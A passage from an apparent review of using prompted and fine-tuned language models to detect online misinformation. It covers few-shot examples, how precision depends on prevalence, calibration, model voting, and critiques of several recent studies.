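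Accuracy also varies with the order of the examples. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lu and colleagues that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30 points. In Liu's experiment, Pythia-1B averaged 56% with eight balanced examples, and its score typically varied by about 35 points in either direction between random arrangements. The same model scored at least 90% with no examples.

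Results also depend on which examples are in the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues drew five different single examples, and the measured accuracy of the whole video system on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. Part of this variation may come from the model that answered the questions, because it saw the examples too. The best draw seemed to improve the system by 16 points over a prompt with no examples, but the average improvement over all five was about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. With four examples per prompt, the range shrank to about 4 points, excluding the set with three "yes" examples. Most misinformation studies draw their examples once, so small differences between their zero-shot and few-shot scores are weak evidence about few-shot prompting in general.

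### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Roslan and Mohd, in *Performance Comparison of Zero-Shot and Two-Shot Prompting in Detecting Fake News*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate political statements from PolitiFact and LIAR on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants-fire". The few-shot prompt had two examples, one rated "Pants-fire" and the other "Mostly-true".

| | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, two examples | Macro-F1, no examples | Macro-F1, two examples |
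|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 28.6% | 29.3% | 0.149 | 0.232 |
| LIAR | 22.0% | 22.6% | 0.126 | 0.199 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 rated about 40 more of the 6,117 statements correctly. Macro-F1, which counts all six ratings equally, rose much more than accuracy, most likely because GPT-3.5 began to use ratings it had neglected. Roslan and Mohd describe the gains as not statistically significant, but they did not run a significance test. They also worded the two prompts differently, so the examples may not be the only cause of the change. The examples didn't help with the format either, as the share of replies that fitted none of the six ratings rose from 0.29% to 0.48%.

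*Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (Shehata, Cohen and Clarke, 2024) found that adding examples to the prompt lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models labelled Twitter rumours from RumourEval, a 2017 competition, as true or false. GPT-4 scored 0.714 with no examples, 0.643 with one and 0.607 with a few, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.679, 0.607 and 0.538. The researchers tried two, four and six examples and reported only the best of these results, so the typical drop with a few examples was probably larger.

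The test had only 28 rumours, so GPT-4's drop from 0.714 to 0.607 amounts to three of them. Shehata and colleagues also used a setting that made the models' answers fairly random. In a scheme where the model first decided whether a rumour was verified, GPT-3.5 improved with more examples, from 0.429 to 0.500. The researchers call the differences small and inconsistent, and a test of 28 rumours can't support a much stronger conclusion.

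### The 2026 cancer study

Pessianzadeh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested 21 models, from small ones such as GPT-4.1-nano to the newest, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Of the 400 posts that the cancer specialists had labelled, ten served as examples and the other 390 as the test set. Each model received prompts with zero to five examples per class, so the longest prompt contained all ten. Every prompt used the same instructions and definition of misinformation and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

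The scores below are weighted F1.

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.885 | 0.896 at best, with two per class |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.75 with one per class, 0.65 with two |

GPT-5.5's improvement amounts to roughly four posts out of 390. It may be this small partly because the test posts were selected from those that four other models had labeled the same way. The specialists later gave the same label as those models about 89% of the time (calculated from the published kappa of 0.78), so a model that always gave the four models' shared label would score about 0.89. The best models all scored close to that, with or without examples. Examples might well make a larger difference on posts where models disagree.

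The smaller models varied more. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 130 test posts, GPT-5.4-nano caught every misinformation post when given no examples, but it also flagged nearly half of the acceptable ones. With one example per class, it still caught 98% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged only 16% of the acceptable posts, seemingly because the examples clarified which posts count as misinformation.

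In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72 with one example per class, then rose to 0.83 with two. In the later version, it kept falling as examples were added. The test posts changed between the versions, and the pool of examples may have changed too, so it is hard to attribute these results to the number of examples alone. Anyone using a small model should test whether examples help it on their own posts.

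Examples made more difference to the questions about each misinformation post. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash on these, with these weighted F1 scores:

| Question | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, three per class | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, three per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the claim | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Seeking or sharing information | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
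| Stage of cancer care | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Writer's stance | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Type of misinformation | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Level of risk | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The models could already identify a post's topic from the category descriptions, so examples helped little with that task. They helped more with the type of misinformation because the specialists used those labels in a way that the descriptions didn't suggest. The prompt described "fabricated content" as completely false information with no factual basis, but the specialists applied it to 72% of the posts, which GPT-4o could only learn from examples.

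The gain is less impressive when compared with simply labelling every post "fabricated content", which would give a weighted F1 of about 0.60. GPT-4o beat that with three examples per class, but not with one or two. Gemini never reached it, and its score varied erratically, from 0.46 with one example per class to 0.25 with two and 0.41 with four. For the level of risk, labelling every post low-risk would score about 0.42, and neither model reached that even with examples. The specialists often disagreed about risk, so their examples did not follow a consistent standard.

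### From 390 posts to 133,813

Pessianzadeh and colleagues then labelled the 133,813 posts that had no human labels, using GPT-4o with one example per class and Gemini 3.0 Flash with five. On the 390 test posts, their weighted F1 scores were 0.891 and 0.893, and both caught 98% of the misinformation. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, but it cost more to run and generally caught less misinformation.

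The two classifiers looked alike on the test posts but not on the full collection. One flagged 2,933 posts in the collection and the other flagged 3,680, but they agreed on only 1,730, about 35% of the 4,883 posts that at least one of them flagged. The test posts were clear cases, split fairly evenly between the classes, while the full collection is mostly acceptable posts and includes all the borderline ones. Classifiers with the same test score can therefore behave very differently on the full collection.

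The researchers treated the 1,730 posts, about 1.3% of the collection, as high-confidence misinformation. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 with one example per class had flagged 7,949 posts, or about 6%. The share of flagged posts about diagnosis and screening fell from 42% in the earlier version to 17% in the later one, while the share about unproven treatments rose from 10% to 45%. The researchers had also changed the models that assigned the topics, so the choice of classifier and examples is not the only possible cause. But readers of the two versions would get very different ideas of which false claims about cancer are common on Reddit.

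### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to draw examples at random from a pool of labelled posts. This keeps researchers from picking easy cases, but a random draw of four or eight posts may include no jokes or questions, where a model most needs guidance. Drawing the same number from each class at least keeps the classes balanced.

Another method is to choose diverse examples that cover the main kinds of post in the collection. For the cancer posts, these might be a blunt false claim, a true personal story, and two posts that ask about an unproven treatment, one labelled as misinformation and the other not. The two posts about the treatment are more useful than two unrelated posts because the difference between them is close to the rule that the annotators are applying. Finding such pairs requires people to label more posts than the prompt will contain.

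A third method changes the examples for every post. The software converts the new post and all the labelled posts into embeddings, then puts the labelled posts nearest to the new one in the prompt. This method is the most likely to supply facts. For example, if the pool contains a post labelled "misinformation" that claims a certain mushroom cures cancer, the model can label another post with the same claim even if its training data did not mention the mushroom.

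Retrieving similar examples can also go wrong. Liu cites a 2024 study by Long and colleagues in which the models' answers followed the labels of the retrieved examples. This helps when the nearest post makes the same claim with the same intent. But a post that mocks the mushroom cure contains most of the same words as one that recommends it, so the software might retrieve several posts that recommend it, all labeled "misinformation". The prompt would then contain only one label, the situation in which Liu's small models failed. Requiring at least one nearby example from each class would reduce the risk. Calibration is also harder with retrieval because the prompt, and therefore its bias, differs for every post.

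### Written rules in place of examples

One sentence of instruction can often replace several examples. Fridman and colleagues' benefit-of-the-doubt rule fits on one line, but a model would need quite a few examples to infer it. The cancer prompt included a similar instruction to answer "No" when there was not enough information. That instruction and the definition may explain why most of the larger models did so well without examples.

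Rules work when people can describe how the annotators chose labels. Examples are more useful when the annotators departed from their own definitions, as with "fabricated content", though rewriting the definition might be better in that case. Rules and examples are also easy to combine, and most of the prompts with examples in these studies include instructions too.

Definitions and other text added to a prompt need the same checks as examples, because they can change how often a model uses each label. Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of zero-shot prompt on political and entertainment news with Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model. Adding a definition of misinformation raised accuracy from 62.1% to 81.5% but macro-F1 only from 60.7% to 62.0%. A prompt that listed underlying causes of misinformation reached 83.6% accuracy, but its macro-F1 fell to 50.4%, which suggests that Mistral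 was mostly choosing the more common label.

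## Accuracy, recall and the rarity of false posts

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a prompted model to label breast cancer videos that came up in TikTok searches. In a check on 50 items, two models both had an accuracy of 0.88, or six mistakes each. The first had a precision and a recall of 0.84, or 16 of 19 misinformation items caught and three false alarms. The second had perfect precision but a recall of 0.68, or 13 of 19 caught and no false alarms. A health service that wants to find and answer false videos would probably prefer the first model, while a platform that deletes whatever the model flags would prefer the second.

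The choice also depends on how common misinformation is. It made up 38% of the items in that check but is far rarer in many collections, which gives a classifier many more chances to flag an acceptable post than a false one.

### The WhatsApp vaccine messages

Dos Santos and colleagues built their dataset from an archive of millions of messages in large public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. They kept messages containing a form of the Portuguese word for vaccine, including disguised spellings such as "v4c1n4", and removed near-duplicates, which left 80,257. Medical professionals then labeled a random sample of 950 of these and judged 286 (30%) to be misinformation. The share of vaccine misinformation among all messages in the groups must be much lower, because most of the archive has nothing to do with health.

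The researchers split the 950 labelled messages into five parts, trained the logistic regression on four (about 760 messages) and tested it on the fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every part. They repeated this eight times with new splits and averaged the scores. Each prompted model saw only eight labelled messages. The scores of one of them, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, had levelled off at that number, and the researchers used it for the other models too, so GPT-5.1 might have done as well with two examples, or better with thirty.

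GPT-5.1 and the logistic regression both had a macro-F1 of about 0.79, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.780. The standard deviation of each score was between 0.02 and 0.03. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.744 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.734. Qwen 3, with 30 billion parameters, scored 0.383, below the 0.41 that a rule flagging nothing would get.

GPT-5.1 and the regression tied, but they made different kinds of errors, and that difference matters most to a user. GPT-5.1 had higher recall, 0.935 against 0.707, so it missed less of the misinformation. About 4% of the messages it labeled acceptable were misinformation, compared with 12.5% for the regression. The regression had higher precision, 0.711 against 0.607, and about four in ten of the messages that GPT-5.1 labeled misinformation were acceptable.

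Some of those errors may be on the 84 messages with tied votes, which count as acceptable. In the most favourable case for GPT-5.1, it flagged all 84. They would then make up nearly half of its 173 false alarms, and its specificity on the remaining messages would be about 85% instead of 74%.

### Precision when false posts are rare

Precision follows from three numbers: the recall r, the specificity s and the prevalence π, which is the share of misinformation among all posts. In a collection of N posts, πN are false, and the classifier flags r × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are acceptable, and it wrongly flags (1 − s) × (1 − π)N of them. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

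precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

For GPT-5.1 on the WhatsApp messages, r is 0.935, s is 0.739 and π is 0.301. The formula gives a precision of 0.281 ÷ (0.281 + 0.182), or 0.61, which matches the published figure.

Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 posts about vaccines are false, a prevalence of 2%, and that both classifiers keep the recall and specificity they had on the WhatsApp messages.

| | GPT-5.1, eight examples | Logistic regression |
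|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity | 0.935 and 0.739 | 0.707 and 0.876 |
| False posts caught, of 200 | 187 | 141 |
| False posts missed | 13 | 59 |
| Acceptable posts flagged, of 9,800 | about 2,560 | about 1,215 |
| Precision | 7% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 87% |

Precision has fallen from 61% to 7% for one classifier and from 71% to 10% for the other, although neither has become worse at telling false posts from true ones. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them, since a rule that flags nothing would be 98% accurate.

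GPT-5.1 suits a team that reads every flagged post and wants to miss as few false posts as possible. The team would read about 2,750 posts, roughly 15 for each false one, and miss 13 false posts. With the regression, it would read about 1,350 posts, roughly 10 for each false one, and miss 59. Both classifiers save a lot of work, since a team reading posts at random would find one false post in 50. Neither is suitable for deleting posts automatically, because GPT-5.1 would remove about 14 acceptable posts for every false one, and the regression about nine.

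Another way of writing the formula makes it clearer what a classifier would need:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = π ÷ (1 − π) × r ÷ (1 − s)

The left side is the odds that a flag is correct, and the right side starts with the odds that any post is false. A flag multiplies those odds by r ÷ (1 − s), which is 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 5.7 for the regression. At a prevalence of 2%, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so a classifier needs a multiplier of 49 for half its flags to be correct. With GPT-5.1's recall, that requires a specificity of about 98%.

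Some classifiers do reach that level on other tasks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a fine-tuned BERT that caught 98.66% of spam text messages and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate ones, a multiplier of 120. Its precision would still be 86% if only 5% of messages were spam, and 71% if 2% were. Spam is probably easier to detect because much of it follows a few templates, while a false claim about a vaccine can look much like a true one.

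Statisticians already knew about this problem. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces it to the base-rate fallacy, which Bar-Hillel discussed in 1980 and which means ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. The paper also cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, who found in 2015 that summaries based on precision change with prevalence, while ROC summaries, which combine recall with the false-alarm rate, do not. F1 is one of the measures that change. GPT-5.1's F1 for misinformation is 0.74 on the WhatsApp messages and would be 0.13 on the 10,000 posts.

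Researchers who want to measure how much misinformation there is, instead of finding individual posts, run into the same difficulty. GPT-5.1 would flag 27% of the 10,000 posts when only 2% are false. If f is the share of posts that a classifier flags, solving for prevalence gives:

π = (f − (1 − s)) ÷ (r + s − 1)

This recovers the 2% if the recall and specificity are exactly right. If GPT-5.1's true specificity on the new posts were 0.75 instead of 0.739, the formula would put the prevalence at 0.4%, a fifth of the true value.

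Specificity can easily change by more than one percentage point from one collection to another, because some acceptable posts are much easier to mistake for misinformation than others. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) took real articles from GossipCop, a standard collection of news articles labelled real or fake, and asked models whether each was fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged real celebrity and lifestyle stories 10.1 percentage points more often than real hard news, such as stories about politics and crime. The gap was 8.8 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference. In the errors Lai sampled, models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, which is a poor reason to call a story fake.

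All the WhatsApp messages were about vaccines, and many of the acceptable ones were angry or political. GPT-5.1 would have a higher specificity on a collection that also contained unrelated messages, such as football results and birthday greetings, so the 10,000-post example is a fair guide only for posts on a disputed subject.

### How common misinformation is

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimated the prevalence of false or misleading content on six platforms in October 2025. Its partners searched in four languages for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Professional fact-checkers labelled 500 posts per platform in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Posts with more views were more likely to enter the sample, so the figures reflect what people saw more than what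 they posted. Prevalence was about 25% on TikTok and about 1% on LinkedIn.

The next table shows the precision the two WhatsApp classifiers would have at some of these levels. Nobody ran either classifier on these platforms, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

| Platform | Prevalence | GPT-5.1's precision | Regression's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 54% | 66% |
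| Facebook | 15% | 39% | 50% |
| Instagram | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These prevalences are probably much higher than those in an ordinary user's feed. The searches covered only topics that attract misinformation, and half of the search terms were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading posts, such as "climate scam". Science Feedback also used GPT-4o-mini to remove gossip, entertainment and sport. Anyone who uses a prevalence figure to predict precision should check that the posts were collected in a similar way.

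Prevalence can also differ greatly within one study. In the TikTok audit, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 54% of the relevant results for searches about alternative medicine by people who had noticed a symptom. It flagged 6.3% when the searches used medical wording, and 3.2% for one group of searches for other patients' stories. If the false-alarm rate is the same in every group, the 3.2% figure means it cannot be much above 3%. A rate of 3% would make nearly half of the flags wrong in the medical searches, but only about 3% of them wrong in the alternative medicine searches. The true gap would then be about 15-fold, not the 8.6-fold gap that Jamie and colleagues report. Their main finding holds, since false alarms would only have made the gap look smaller, but the 6.3% figure is much less reliable than the 54%.

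### Test posts that models helped to choose

Pessianzadeh and colleagues ran two classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 133,813 cancer posts from Reddit. Each had a recall of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.83 on the 390 test posts, but these figures are not a good guide to the full collection because models had helped to choose the test posts.

To find enough misinformation for the experts to label, the researchers first had Qwen label the whole collection, and it flagged 1,813 posts. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku then labelled those posts and an equal number that Qwen had not flagged. All three agreed with Qwen's flag on only 369 of the 1,813. The researchers drew 200 posts from the 369 and another 200 from posts that all four models had labelled acceptable.

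The experts judged that 161 of the 400 posts were misinformation. Nearly all of these must have come from the 200 that the models had flagged, because the published kappa of 0.78 between the models' shared label and the experts' label implies that the experts found only about two to four in the other 200. Recall on this test therefore mostly measures whether GPT-4o catches misinformation that four other models have already caught. It caught 153 of the 156 misinformation posts that remained after the researchers set some aside as examples. It missed three, about the same number of false posts as the four models had failed to flag.

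The test includes only 200 of the 132,400 posts that Qwen passed, and two of those 200 were misinformation. If the same 1% rate holds for all the posts that Qwen passed, about 1,300 of them are misinformation, compared with the 1,730 posts that GPT-4o and Gemini both flagged. Two posts are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the real number could be a few hundred or several thousand, and the test gives little reason to think that the classifiers would catch them.

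The overlap between the two classifiers on the full collection also casts doubt on the recall, which could be 98% for both only if many of their flags were wrong. If GPT-4o and Gemini each caught 98% of the misinformation, at least 96% of it would be among the 1,730 posts that both flagged, so the collection could contain only about 1,800 misinformation posts. More than a third of GPT-4o's 2,933 flags and about half of Gemini's 3,680 would then be wrong. Only one classifier flagged each of the other 3,153 flagged posts. If half of the posts that only GPT-4o flagged and half of those that only Gemini flagged are misinformation, GPT-4o's recall is about 70% at most.

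The specificity of 0.83, by contrast, is misleadingly low. Because only 161 posts were misinformation, the experts must have rejected at least 39 of the 200 posts that all four models flagged. A fifth model will probably also flag a post that four others wrongly flagged, and these rejected posts account for most of the false alarms, of which GPT-4o had 40 and Gemini 39. The test contained 234 posts that were not misinformation, so a classifier that wrongly flagged only those 39 would have a specificity of 0.83.

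That figure can't be right for the full collection. With a false-alarm rate of 17%, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged more than 22,000 posts, but it flagged only 2,933 in all, or 2.2%. Even if every one of those flags were wrong, its specificity would be almost 98%. So the test probably overstates recall and certainly understates specificity, and calculating precision from the two published figures at a prevalence of 1% or 2% gives a meaningless result.

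### A sample made up mostly of false posts

Misinformation can also be too common in a test. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, compared OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with a human panel on posts from X, taken from MuMiN, a collection with labels based on fact-checkers' verdicts. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an accuracy of 67.2% and an F1 of 78.3%, while the panel had 70.1% and 81%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo could do the initial screening, with people handling the harder cases.

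They report that 88% of the posts were misinformation, but the scores of all four models fit a sample of 61 posts of which 44, or 72%, were false. The table below uses those counts.

| | Accuracy | F1 | False posts flagged | Accurate posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 78.3% | 36 of 44 | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 72.3% | 30 of 44 | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.4% | 26 of 44 | 6 of 17 |
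| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 27 of 44 | 5 of 17 |
| Flagging everything | 72.1% | 83.8% | 44 of 44 | 17 of 17 |

A rule that flags every post as false would beat both GPT-4 Turbo and the people on accuracy and F1. If 88% of the posts really were false, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its F1 to 94%.

The panel's scores don't show much skill either, since they imply that it flagged 80% to 90% of the accurate posts. The researchers recruited 25 students and kept 18, partly because those students' answers matched the MuMiN labels. They then scored the panel against the same labels, which would tend to inflate its scores.

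The F1 ranking of the models is also doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo has the highest F1 because it flagged the most posts, which raises F1 when most posts are false. GPT-3.5 flagged 61% of the false posts and 29% of the accurate ones, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 82% and 71%. By this comparison, GPT-3.5 was better at telling false posts from accurate ones, but the evidence is weak because only 17 posts were accurate.

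The same problem affects the comparison of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 65.6% with no examples, 68.9% with a few and 72.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each increase amounts to two posts out of 61, and flagging every post would also score 72.1%. The abstract gives a different figure for step-by-step reasoning, 67.2%. The study is not good evidence that people are better than models at spotting misinformation, or that models are nearly as good as people.

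### Wording and false alarms

Users can move a prompted classifier towards higher recall or higher precision. The easiest way is to change the wording of the prompt, but the effect of wording is also the hardest to control. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a test on a related task, spotting references made up by a language model. The test compared four versions of a prompt, including one that encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain and one with compressed instructions, on 150 references. Changing the wording could move the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Across the four models tested, 17% of verdicts differed from those given with the standard prompt. GPT-5.1 was the most sensitive, with about 26% of its verdicts differing.

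On the WhatsApp messages, the specificity of GPT-5.1 and the regression differed by about 14 points, which is within that range. The WhatsApp prompt, which did not define misinformation, may therefore explain GPT-5.1's tendency to flag messages as much as the model itself does.

A prompt change that helps one model may do little for another. When Lai's prompt described the model as a fact-checker of entertainment news, DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms fell by about half with no detectable loss of recall, but GPT-5.2 barely improved. Adding examples to the prompt can also change the balance between recall and specificity. On the cancer posts, GPT-5.5's recall rose from 0.91 with no examples to 0.96 with two per class, while its specificity fell from 0.87 to 0.85. Its weighted F1 rose by only about 0.01, so that measure barely reflected the change.

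### Confidence scores

A classifier that returns only 0 or 1 has one fixed balance between recall and precision. A logistic regression returns a probability, so its user can choose the cut-off above which a message counts as misinformation. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Dos Santos and colleagues compare GPT-5.1 and the regression at one setting each, so their results don't show whether the regression would have higher or lower specificity than GPT-5.1 if its cut-off were lowered to match GPT-5.1's recall of 0.935. The fairest way to choose between two classifiers is to compare their false alarms at the same recall.

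Users can get a similar dial from a prompted model by asking how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a post is misinformation. Ideally the model would be calibrated, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration in 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the chance baseline of 0.1875. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than the baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

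The results are worse on judgements like those in misinformation research. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, asked eight models to score texts for qualities such as politeness and emotion, and counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human score. Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness in every model. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 47 points.

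Keeping only a model's most confident labels can make a study less accurate. Wang, Deng and Yang used GPT-5-nano to label about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee as favouring tighter or looser policy, then estimated how strongly the committee's stance followed inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the labels whose confidence was above 90. The sentences the model labelled confidently were evidently not a fair sample of all the sentences.

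Misinformation may have the same problem, because models tend to be most confident about blunt false claims. Wojtczak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between confidence and correctness on questions about a post's content, but only 0.33 (not statistically significant) on questions about the writer's intent. A high cut-off could therefore keep crude falsehoods and remove insinuations and misleading anecdotes. That may be fine for a moderation queue, but it would distort a study of which kinds of misinformation people post.

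A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if the model is right more often when it is more confident. The user can try several cut-offs on labelled posts and pick the best one, as Pelrine and colleagues did with GPT-4, without treating a score of 90 as a 90% chance of being right. The labelled posts need to resemble the collection being classified, because a cut-off chosen where a third of posts are false will produce far more false alarms than correct flags where 2% are false.

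### Requiring two models to agree

Combining two classifiers also changes the balance. If a post counts as misinformation only when both models flag it, false alarms fall and so does recall. If one flag is enough, both rise. Suppose that two models each have a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. At a prevalence of 2%, the results would be:

| Rule | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
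|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Both must flag | 0.64 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Either may flag | 0.96 | 0.81 | 9% |

Requiring agreement looks very worthwhile here, since it quadruples precision and loses only a fifth of the recall. Real models gain less because their errors are correlated. They are trained on much the same text and misclassify the same angry messages and odd headlines.

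Pessianzadeh and colleagues tried both rules with GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash:

| Rule | Misinformation caught, of 156 | False alarms, of 234 | Flagged in the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 153 | 40 | 2,933 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash alone | 153 | 39 | 3,680 |
| Both must flag | 152 | 37 | 1,730 |
| Either may flag | 154 | 42 | 4,883 |

On the test posts, the two models' flags overlapped by 96%, so requiring both models to flag a post, instead of accepting either model's flag, removed only two or three false alarms. This high overlap is to be expected, because four other models had already agreed on these posts. On the full collection, the overlap was 35%, and accepting either model's flag would have produced almost three times as many posts as requiring both.

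The researchers chose to require agreement, which had the best weighted F1 on the test by 0.003. This was sensible for describing typical misinformation, which was their purpose, and they warn that the resulting 1.29% is not an estimate of prevalence. A moderator looking for dangerous advice to cancer patients would have good reason to accept either flag.

With three or more models, a majority vote is a compromise between the two rules. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested votes on social media posts about US elections, with labels such as hate speech and satire. A majority of three models generally agreed better with the crowd workers' majority label than single models did, especially when the three came from different companies. A majority of five did slightly worse than a majority of three. The vote worked best for clearly defined categories and did poorly on satire, where the models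 probably make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

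## Prompted models compared with fine-tuned ones

Fine-tuning, unlike voting among prompted models, can correct a mistake that all of those models make, because a model trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled posts can learn labelling habits that the annotators never wrote down.

In four comparisons from 2025 and 2026, fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones, twice by more than 40 percentage points. Some of these margins look much smaller on closer examination.

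### Ten datasets in five languages

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Three contain real and fake news, three contain tweets about COVID-19 labelled harmful or harmless, and four concern political slant. The training sets ranged from 645 items to about 45,000. The researchers fine-tuned seven encoder models and four larger language models. They also prompted three of the larger models without fine-tuning them: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral Nemo.

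Each prompted model received five kinds of prompt. The simplest named the task and the labels, and the second added an expert's definition. The third contained a codebook, which for fake news listed ten things to check, such as the source, the tone, one-sidedness and signs of satire. Most of these concern style or sourcing more than whether the story is true. The fourth, few-shot prompts, included up to ten labelled examples per class, and the fifth asked for step-by-step analysis.

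The researchers chose the few-shot examples either at random or with a determinantal point process, which favours examples that differ from each other. This method converts the labelled items into embeddings, records the similarity of each pair in a matrix K, and picks a set of examples with a probability proportional to the determinant of the part of K for that set. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 have a determinant of 0.10, while two unrelated items with a similarity of 0.2 have a determinant of 0.96, so the unrelated pair is about ten times as likely to be picked.

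Choosing diverse examples instead of random ones did not consistently improve results, and neither did adding more examples. On partisan news articles, Llama's F1 fell from 0.75 with one random example per class to 0.59 with ten. Those articles average about 735 tokens, so the longer prompt contained roughly 15,000 tokens of examples, which is a lot for a small model to use well.

The table gives the best weighted F1 any model reached with each method on the fake-news and harmful-tweet datasets. The last column gives the score for assigning every item the more common label, calculated from the published class shares.

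| Dataset | No examples | Codebook | Random examples | Diverse examples | Step by step | Fine-tuned | One label for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news headlines | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Spanish news | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Portuguese news | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Arabic tweets | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
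| Bulgarian tweets | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| English tweets | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A fine-tuned model has the best score in every row. Maggini and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting in 28 of 33 cases for the larger language models. The exceptions they describe all involve Qwen. For example, it scored 0.81 on the partisan articles when prompted with a codebook and 0.68 after fine-tuning, though a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.87. Step-by-step prompts were usually the worst choice, and using one lowered Mistral's F1 on English tweets from 0.72 to 0.25.

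Fine-tuning showed its clearest advantage on the English headlines. A fine-tuned Llama reached 0.95, while the best prompted model did no better than labeling every headline real.

The tweet results are much weaker evidence. About 97% of the Bulgarian test tweets are harmless, so labelling every tweet harmless gives an F1 of about 0.95, higher than nearly all the fine-tuned models. ModernBERT-large, one of the fine-tuned models, had an accuracy of 96.5% and an F1 of 0.949, almost exactly the same as that rule.

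On the English tweets, the fine-tuned encoder mDeBERTaV3 had an accuracy of 91.5% and an F1 of 0.874. A model that called every tweet harmless would get the same scores on a set that is 91.5% harmless. About 91% of the training tweets are harmless, but only 84% of the test tweets are. Some of the fine-tuned models may therefore have been tested on different tweets from the prompted ones, and if so the gap between 0.83 and 0.92 means little. For Arabic, XLM-RoBERTa has the top fine-tuned score, but its published accuracy is 91.7% in all three languages, which looks like a mistake in the table. The next best fine-tuned model scored 0.87, two points above a prompted Qwen.

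### Scores too low to be guesses

The Spanish and Portuguese news sets are half real and half fake, so random guessing should give about 50% accuracy. Mistral classified 14.5% of the Spanish articles correctly with a plain prompt. Llama classified 21% of the Spanish articles and 26% of the Portuguese articles correctly.

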